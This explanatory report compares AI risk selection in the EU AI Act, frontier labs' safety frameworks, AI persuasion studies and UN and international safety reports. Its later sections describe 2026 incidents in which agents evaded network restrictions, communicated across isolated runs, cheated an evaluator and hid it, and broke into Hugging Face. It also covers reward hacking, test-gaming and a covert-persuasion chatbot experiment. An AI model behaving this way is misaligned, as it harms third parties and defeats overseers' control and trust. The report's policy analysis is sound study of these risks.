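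The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for such models. The Council began to discuss them later that year, and in December 2022 it proposed extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways. ChatGPT had appeared only days earlier, so its success cannot explain the Council's text, although it probably influenced Parliament. In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for the developers of what it called foundation models, regardless of how customers used the models. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted such binding rules and preferred codes of conduct.

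The compromise of December 2023 created two levels of rules for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Their providers must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

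The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, one chip would need about 317 years to perform that many, and 10,000 chips together would need less than twelve days. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

The threshold selects cases very differently from Annex III. Regulators can apply it before anyone has used a model or been harmed by it, so it avoids selection on the outcome. But computing power measures danger only indirectly. A better training method can produce the same capabilities with fewer operations, and a model below the threshold can still do damage if someone misuses it. *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission's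 research arm has published studies proposing other thresholds.

### A failed selection or ordinary lawmaking

A critic could say that the original selection failed because the Commission listed uses, which left no place for a technology not built for any particular use. Adding more uses would not have solved this, and neither would Article 7, which allows additions only within the existing areas. If the proposal had passed unchanged in 2021, the EU would have needed a new law within about two years.

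In the proposal's defence, it was still a draft when lawmakers discovered the gap, and the ordinary legislative process let them change the law's structure as well as its list. In 2026, the May review identified AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent as a possible gap in the bans, and the Digital Omnibus banned such systems from 2 December. In both cases, lawmakers dealt with a harm that did not fit the eight areas by adding a rule elsewhere.

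The selection could still be a poor one even though the process worked. General-purpose models and sexual deepfakes had the attention from ministers and newspapers that is needed to amend a European law. Less conspicuous uses would have to be added under Article 7, which the Commission has not yet used to add anything. Companion chatbots will be a better test than ChatGPT was, because they fall outside the listed areas and the evidence about them is still accumulating. How well the list protects people in the areas it covers will remain unknown until the duties apply.

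### Testing before release

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, investigate providers and fine them up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, while Meta had not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

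The first dispute arose from tests that summer in which an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's first requests to leading providers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act even covers models that escape from a test.

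Some lawyers think the Act does not apply if a model escapes while a company is testing it before release. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, which seems to fit such a case closely. Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

The argument has several weak points. In *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the second exemption is narrow, because a model that a company trains to sell or uses to improve its products does not serve science alone. It also argues that a company puts a system into service when its own staff start using it, so the first exemption ends then, not at public release. Apollo Research concedes that this question is open,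 whereas a Californian law expressly covers risks from internal use.

Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* notes. An agent that attacks a real company is plainly acting outside the laboratory. But the companies could say that the term does not apply to these break-ins, because the Act uses it for planned tests outside the laboratory that gather data on a system, and nobody planned the break-ins.

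The Commission's best argument may be that the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from development as well as from sale and use. That duty would mean little if the Act exempted everything before release. The duty is easier to enforce if the escaped model was already on the market than if it had never been released.

Annex III does not help resolve this, because a laboratory test is not a use in education, policing or any other listed area. The harm begins at the company, and the Act applies to the company only through the later rules on models.

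As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

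## The risk categories that frontier AI companies track

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses of AI, whereas frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, choose their risk categories by capability. They ask what a model could help someone do, or could do by itself, wherever people use it. A company can test before release whether a model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, but it can't inspect every school and hospital where its chatbot ends up.

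The companies publish their categories in safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A test result in one of these categories can delay a release or halt development. The frameworks set no such consequences for capabilities outside these categories.

### From threat model to threshold

For each risk category, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) first sets out a threat model, which describes how the capability could lead to severe harm, and then defines two thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" capability if it opens an unprecedented one.

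In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps someone with only basic technical training make a known threat, compared with what that person could do with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole process without human intervention. A group of senior staff reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders, who decide. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

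The table compares the main risk categories of three companies. Anthropic's categories are the threat models in its latest risk report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

| Company and document | Date | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
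| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Anthropic, Risk Report | August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, chemical and biological weapons |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |

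None of the four lists includes medicine, education, employment or public administration. The lists have also changed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) stated that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly to address misuse by people. Ten months later, misalignment was one of Anthropic's three threat models.

The companies read each other's frameworks, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's partly informed its own criteria, so the overlap between the lists is not independent confirmation that these are the worst risks of AI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the independent AI model evaluator METR, finds many shared components but stresses that each policy takes its own approach to risk.

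### Five criteria applied to persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. Version 2 dropped it and introduced five criteria, all of which a risk must meet to become a "Tracked Category". The table paraphrases the criteria and applies them to persuasion. The judgements in the last column are rough and are not OpenAI's, because the company did not publish a criterion-by-criterion assessment.

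| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway from the capability to severe harm | Passes, for example if a campaign turns people against a vaccine during an epidemic |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful, since a change of opinion is easier to measure than the harm that follows |
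| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Doubtful, since a manipulated election is neither in itself |
| Net new | An outcome impossible at that scale, by that actor or at that cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably passes, since nobody could then hold millions of individual conversations cheaply |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm felt immediately, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Mostly fails, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back, though election results tend to stand |

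The definition of severe harm seems to have mattered most. OpenAI explains in the framework that it covers only risks that meet this definition, and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It adds that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, OpenAI instead restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, has rules on how its models should behave, and investigates misuse such as influence operations.

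Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That summary is fair, but readers could take it to mean that OpenAI considered manipulation harmless, which the company did not say.

OpenAI could have kept persuasion as a "Research Category", its label for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but might contribute to severe harm, and that it promises to study further. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons into this group, partly because nobody can fully study them without access to classified information. A risk that is severe but hard to measure can therefore stay in the framework as a subject of research. OpenAI did not give persuasion this status, which suggests that difficulty of measurement was not the main reason for dropping it.

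The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had thought the inclusion of persuasion was one of the first version's strengths, since similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. He agreed that many of the problems also need a response from society, but he did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He also complained more generally that the framework applies only to specific, named threats that meet every criterion, which excludes any danger that nobody has yet described precisely.

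OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement makes the exclusion harder to defend. The company tracks self-improvement because rapidly accelerating AI research could have severe consequences, though it concedes these are hard to predict. Faster research doesn't kill anyone directly, so its path to thousands of deaths is as indirect as persuasion's. OpenAI could reply that runaway acceleration might weaken human control over AI, and that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. This distinction is reasonable, but the five criteria don't settle which indirect pathways to take seriously, so it depends on a separate judgement.

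OpenAI still studies models that manipulate people to carry out an attack or escape control, but under categories other than persuasion. Its research category on long-range autonomy includes models that trick people into helping with an attack, and the one on undermining safeguards includes deception. OpenAI removed models' influence on public opinion from its risk categories.

### How persuasive AI turned out to be

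Two large studies in 2026 tested AI persuasion after OpenAI had stopped tracking it, and they point in different directions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people persuade others, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

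Compared with the control group, AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Randomly recruited members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, canvassers from a fundraising firm by 6.9, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points, still about four points behind the AI.

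The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

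In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But AI's influence on opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months after the policy conversations. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions, or any effect on a new decision about donating.

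Everybody in these experiments had agreed to a conversation meant to change their mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

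The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. If the payment had been on a ballot, the estimated gain would have been 1 percentage point for the campaign and 21 for the conversation, though the campaign's 1-point gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The secret persuader's main problem was a lack of opportunity. After five weeks, only a third of the targeted users had come across the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the home page. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered it. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its Claude models in one week of September 2026.

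Exposure was only part of the explanation. Users whose chats gave the chatbot the most chances to raise the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats gave it the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about household budgets probably persuades much less than a sustained argument. Targeted users were also somewhat more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

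The two studies are compatible, because one measures how persuasive AI is in conversations meant to persuade, and the other measures what happens when such conversations are rare. Their results differ because they selected different cases. Survey experiments examine only conversations meant to persuade, so they can't show how much persuasion people encounter in everyday life.

The researchers in the field experiment chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change and paid people to use the chatbot, which probably made persuasion easier. On the other hand, they kept the chatbot's instructions subtle and did not train it to be more persuasive. A campaign that openly invited voters to debate an AI would be closer to the British experiments, as long as enough voters accepted.

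Under OpenAI's criteria, the British results strengthen the case that AI persuasion is net new, because a company can now offer at low cost something that outperforms champion debaters. The American results make it less measurable in the framework's sense, because a laboratory test of persuasiveness doesn't closely track the harm if the harm depends mostly on how often people have such conversations. The effect also fades, which counts against calling the harm irremediable, although it may only need to last until election day. Neither study measures anything like thousands of deaths, so a reader who accepts OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no strong reason to reconsider the exclusion.

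### Harms that the criteria filter out

A risk must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to pass its test. The German Ethics Council applied a similar filter to its overarching topics, each of which had to be relevant to all four of its fields. OpenAI's filter disfavours several kinds of harm, regardless of what the evidence about them eventually shows.

Gradual harms are unlikely to meet the last criterion. If AI slowly displaced workers across an economy, the damage could exceed hundreds of billions of dollars and so count as severe. But it would not be immediate, and it would probably not count as irremediable either, because governments could respond with benefits or retraining. The loss of skills among doctors, one of the German Ethics Council's main worries in medicine, is also unlikely to meet the criterion.

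Harms spread thinly over many people are easy to miss because no single case is serious. Suppose ten million voters used a chatbot with a secret political instruction, and the estimate of 1 percentage point were exact. About 100,000 of them would change sides, which could decide a close election, yet no individual conversation would look remarkable and nobody would be injured.

Some harms are hard to measure by testing a model because they arise in the people or institutions that use it. An evaluator can count how many steps of a laboratory procedure a model gets right, but no comparable test of the model would reveal that officials in a benefits office have stopped questioning its recommendations. Fairness researchers, among whom the COMPAS data was popular, also tended to study what they could easily measure.

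Finally, the requirement that a risk be net new tends to exclude old harms that AI makes somewhat worse. Courts and employers discriminated long before 2021, so bias in software could qualify only if it caused severe harm on a scale or at a cost that was previously impossible. Bias was prominent in nearly every assessment discussed so far, but it is absent from the main categories of all three companies. The companies' research may well find bias in their models, but such a finding cannot move a model across a threshold in OpenAI's framework.

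### The case for a short list

OpenAI defends its high bar by saying that it wants to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their magnitude. This is reasonable, because a society can notice, debate and correct a gradual harm but may get no second chance after an engineered pandemic. Staff who must also assess bias, job losses and political influence before each release have less time for the tests that could prevent such a disaster. Testing before release may also be poorly suited to slow social effects, which depend on what millions of people do with the model afterwards.

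*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, divides the work in a similar way. It recommends tests before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, where consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Where effects build up over time, it recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment. This supports OpenAI's short list for release decisions, but it also means that someone has to monitor the slower effects.

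OpenAI also handles other harms outside its framework. It has rules on political uses, and its *Safety* page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from October 2026. The framework requires safeguards before the release of a model that helps novices make a biological weapon, but it has no threshold that requires anything when a new model is twice as persuasive as the last one. OpenAI can still investigate people who misuse the more persuasive model after its release.

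The companies also choose their own categories, much as European governments helped decide which police uses the AI Act would cover. A company has a commercial reason to prefer categories that let few of its products' everyday effects block a release. This incentive doesn't show that OpenAI dropped persuasion for commercial reasons, and the categories it does track are also expensive for it.

Anthropic's risk reports suggest that the measurability criterion can be hard to apply. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the company's February 2026 claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support it. This finding doesn't show that the risk was high. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but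 noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

Even the risks that companies track can be hard to measure. Anthropic was right to assess misalignment anyway, since it would be worse to leave out a potentially catastrophic risk because the tests are poor. The same argument could apply to harmful manipulation if it can be severe enough.

### Manipulation returns through the law

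OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four risk categories, one of which is harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI (2026) published this second framework on 28 May to show how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The four categories are those named in the EU code. The company said that its own approach was still based on the Preparedness Framework, so the new category reflects legal requirements more than a change in the company's views. The two persuasion studies of 2026 had not yet appeared when the framework was published.

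OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It defines three tiers of capability for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of the other risks before release, but thinks monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with manipulation. The law has therefore added manipulation to the list of risks but has not yet set a threshold for it.

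The second framework also has a lower threshold for severe harm. It includes risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework sets far higher figures for deaths and damage but doesn't say that the harm must come from one incident. The second framework's lower threshold therefore includes smaller disasters, but it does little to include harms spread over many separate cases.

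OpenAI announced further changes on 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, had Critical capability in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to develop the framework so that it connects safeguards across training and deployment.

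Meanwhile, the old categories stayed in use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework, the first model to reach that level. Later that month, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make such practices official. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* was presenting the company's safeguards in three stages: research, internal use and public release.

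These changes mainly affect when OpenAI checks its models. The 2025 framework focused on planned deployments, including some inside the company, and required safeguards during development only for the most dangerous capabilities. The break-in showed the weakness of this approach, because the harm came from a test. A framework can thus cover the right capability but require checks at the wrong time. OpenAI addressed this problem in its August announcement but did not mention persuasion.

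## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on general-purpose AI for governments, which asked for it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts take part, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers. The report does not recommend policies. When Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) revised it, they dropped six chapters on risks, compared with the one risk category OpenAI dropped when revising its safety framework.

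Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations panel that published its own assessment of AI in July 2026. The two editions of the Safety Report and the UN assessment appeared within 18 months and concentrate on general-purpose AI. Because Bengio led or helped lead all three, his opinions are unlikely to explain any differences in the risks they emphasise. Scope, mandate, the other authors and new evidence are better explanations.

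### Thirteen risk chapters become eight

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) grouped the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The second edition, from February 2026, has the same three groups but fewer chapters. The table gives each chapter's approximate length, based on the page numbers in the tables of contents.

| Group | Chapter | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
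|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content and crime | 5 | 5 |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of opinion | 5 | 7 |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Malfunctions | Reliability | 4 | 5 |
| Malfunctions | Bias | 8 | none |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Systemic risks | Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Systemic risks | Global research divide | 4 | none |
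| Systemic risks | Market concentration | 5 | none |
| Systemic risks | Environment | 11 | none |
| Systemic risks | Privacy | 5 | none |
| Systemic risks | Copyright | 5 | none |
| Systemic risks | Human autonomy | none | 7 |
| *All risk chapters* | | 87 | 51 |

The four chapters on malicious use fill 26 pages in both editions, but their share of the pages on risks rose from 30 to 51 per cent, while the share on systemic risks fell from 45 to 24 per cent. The shares changed mainly because the writers removed other subjects, but someone who judges priorities by length would conclude that misuse had become a much larger part of the problem. The editions may fit different amounts of text on a page, so the shares are more informative than the raw counts.

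The longest risk chapter in the 2025 International AI Safety Report was on the environment, and it was a page longer than the one on loss of control. The 2026 report has no risk chapter on the environment, and its longest is on loss of control.

### The reasons for the narrower scope

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their new focus "makes the scope of this Report narrower than that of the 2025 Report". They name bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the earlier edition covered. They don't mention the global research divide or market concentration, whose chapters were also dropped.

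The International AI Safety Report now concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio writes that the change followed extensive consultation. He gives two reasons for it: a rigorous review can be especially valuable because these risks are highly uncertain, and a narrower report complements other efforts, including the UN panel's.

The rule goes back to the Bletchley Park summit, where governments declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. They also recognised broader concerns, including human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. This distinction explains why the report dropped its chapters on bias and privacy better than it explains the other four omissions. Market concentration is closely tied to the frontier, since few companies can afford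 to train the most capable models. The environmental burden also grows as developers use more computing power. The report still covers fake sexual images under criminal activity, although people can make them with simple apps.

A more generous reading is that emerging risks are those that get worse as models improve. Biological weapons, loss of control and job losses fit this description. Copyright infringement fits it poorly, because a weak model can reproduce somebody's book as well as a strong one. But there would still be good reason to give the environment and market concentration a chapter. As with the German Ethics Council's criteria for its four fields, the published rule is consistent with the selection but would also allow a different one.

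The report added a chapter on human autonomy, so it did not simply narrow its focus to weapons and hacking. The chapter brings the series closer to the work of the German Ethics Council, whose guiding question was whether machines expand or diminish human authorship.

### New evidence or new scope

The opening summaries of the two editions also differ because the evidence changed. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that many companies were investing in AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight. A year later, the second edition could report the length of programming tasks that such agents reliably completed. By then, several companies had also released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Security analyses indicated that state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. Testing before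 release had also become harder because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them.

The 2025 edition covered all of these subjects, so a change of scope can't explain the new conclusions about them. But Bengio and colleagues attribute the six missing chapters to their new focus, not to any finding that bias had declined or data centres had become cleaner. Someone who compares only the two lists of risks could easily mistake this editorial decision for a scientific one.

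Some of the missing subjects still appear in the 2026 edition. It lists among the year's key developments that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the figure is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This would have suited a chapter on global inequality, though the 2025 chapter was about who develops AI, not who uses it. Sexual images made without consent, a violation of privacy, are still covered under crime, but the 2025 chapter on technical methods for protecting privacy has no counterpart in the 2026 table of contents. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes in a foreword that the 2026 edition reviews the concentration of power, which has no chapter of its own.

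A topic can stay in an assessment but stop being treated as a risk, as happened with energy. In 2025, Bengio listed energy use among the concerns that a powerful new model might affect. The 2026 executive summary instead presents energy as a possible bottleneck for AI progress.

### Seven areas at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. It appointed 40 members from all regions of the world in February 2026. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, with findings in seven areas:

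- the state of AI research and where it is heading
- uses of AI in agriculture, education, health and science
- effects on the economy
- effects on security, wider systems and the environment
- democracy, human rights and the information people receive
- the flourishing of individuals and cultures, including personal autonomy and the safety of children
- the governance, management and reliability of AI

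The panel did not explain why it chose these seven areas, except to say that it did not aim to consider every opportunity and risk and had focused on "some of the most pressing ones". The areas resemble the disciplines of the members appointed by the General Assembly, which included technical and applied AI, safety and infrastructure, and policy, ethics and impact. The choice may therefore reflect the members' expertise more than any rule. The panel had about three months for the work, which left little time to test alternatives.

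Only some of the seven areas are case domains. Health and agriculture are areas of use, human rights are something AI can harm, and governance is a response to harm. The same problem can therefore appear under several areas. For example, the panel discusses fabricated images and recordings under security, democracy and child safety. This repetition makes a harm that spans several domains less likely to be left out, but it also makes it harder to tell how important the panel thought each harm was.

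The order of risks in the executive summary gives some indication of the panel's priorities, although it is not an explicit ranking. The summary begins its discussion of risks with negative effects on human rights, social systems and the environment. Its first examples are AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and sexual deepfakes. It then discusses sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which the panel links to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Persuasion, cyberattacks and the burden on disadvantaged groups follow. Possible catastrophes, such as novices using AI for biological attacks or agents that people can't control, appear only after these.

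Not every news outlet kept this order. The Kurdish outlet Rudaw opened its story with a warning that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control. The panel wrote that there are no scientific guarantees "that AI agents will not violate instructions". This is a narrower claim, because an agent can violate an instruction while people are still able to switch it off.

### What the grouping does to health and jobs

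Health and education were also among the German Ethics Council's four fields, and its chief worries there included doctors and teachers losing their skills. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is mainly favourable about the same fields. It reports that AI built for specific tasks is delivering measurable gains, provided that local conditions are right. One of its examples is India, where AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Patients benefited because an existing network of clinics could treat them afterwards.

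The difference arises partly because the panel's mandate requires it to assess opportunities as well as risks. CDEI had a similar brief in 2020, and its experts also gave more attention than FRA's interviewees to what patients lose when a tool goes unused. But the difference also depends on how the panel sorted its material, because it discusses people who turn to chatbots for therapy under individual flourishing, not under health. It reports that at least 24 per cent of American adults use chatbots this way, that studies found harmful responses in 9 per cent of interactions, and that court cases link some deaths to chatbots. If the health section had included this material, its main message would almost certainly have been less favourable.

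The panel did consider the loss of skills. It describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised mathematics, some of them with AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice, and those with a tutor that gave only guided hints did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. An assessor who measured only the practice sessions would have recommended both tools.

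AI's measured effect on jobs differs by country. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That is plausible, though the panel does not limit the Danish finding to young workers in exposed occupations, as it does the American one. Generalising from either country alone would have been misleading. The panel warns that most of the economic evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so the available research had already narrowed the choice of cases.

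### A brief about one incident

The panel can also publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. In July 2026 it named possible subjects, including the environment, child safety, and the effectiveness of governance. The first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, appeared on 21 September and covered something that had become public only that summer.

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating AI agents in cybersecurity. The agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. They got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between test runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

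According to Scientific American, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company had found no sign of changes to its public models, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A highly capable research model that only OpenAI staff could use was mainly responsible.

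The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one possible route to losing control of AI. It explains how training can produce such behaviour. Developers reward a model for high scores, so it may learn to get the score without doing the task properly (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). More capable models are better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. The panel notes that failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, but recommends none of them.

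### Whether one case was enough

One well-documented incident can establish that AI agents are able to leave a test and break into another company without a person directing each step, and that this can happen outside a contrived laboratory experiment. Ten more incidents would add little evidence for either conclusion.

The incident can't show how often agents behave this way, because the panel chose it for what the agents did. It was also the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI had identified from its models, so Collier and Mahoney's warning about generalising from extreme cases applies.

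The panel mostly respected this limit. It did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and it said that stopping this incident does not show that people will be able to control more capable agents. It also drew on wider research on misalignment. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio questioned how companies train agents in general, but he did so because the incident was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals.

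The panel is bolder elsewhere in the press release, announcing that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which a failure at one company cannot establish. The German Ethics Council had also worded its conclusions more broadly at the launch than in its opinion. The generalising step may go wrong most often in press releases, because they have to fit a long argument into a few sentences for journalists.

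The evidence about the case also has gaps. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies and on an outside investigation by two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July (Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. For much of the period from May to July, the panel therefore probably depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

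A single case is weakest as evidence about causes. In the press release, Bengio recalls researchers' long-standing warning that people could lose control of an agent if its goal is misaligned, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents this. All three conditions were present, so one cannot tell from the incident which mattered most. By Geddes's reasoning, the panel would have needed cases in which one condition was missing, such as the same agents in a properly sealed environment, or other agents in the same leaky one.

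The panel could have come closer to such a comparison by including other companies, such as Anthropic, whose model had also got into outside systems during tests that summer. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws a parallel with an incident at Anthropic and calls the OpenAI case a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI system pursuing success at its task in ways its developers did not intend. If that is right, the mechanism should be visible in several cases, and a brief covering them would have been more convincing. It would also have taken longer, and the panel wanted to publish while world leaders were meeting in New York.

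### Misaligned agents or careless companies

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object more fundamentally to the choice of case. They ask why the panel began with this incident and why it treated the incident as a problem of AI agents. In their view, the choice assumes that agents create a new class of risk, when the cause may have been a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate options and enforces the rules weakly.

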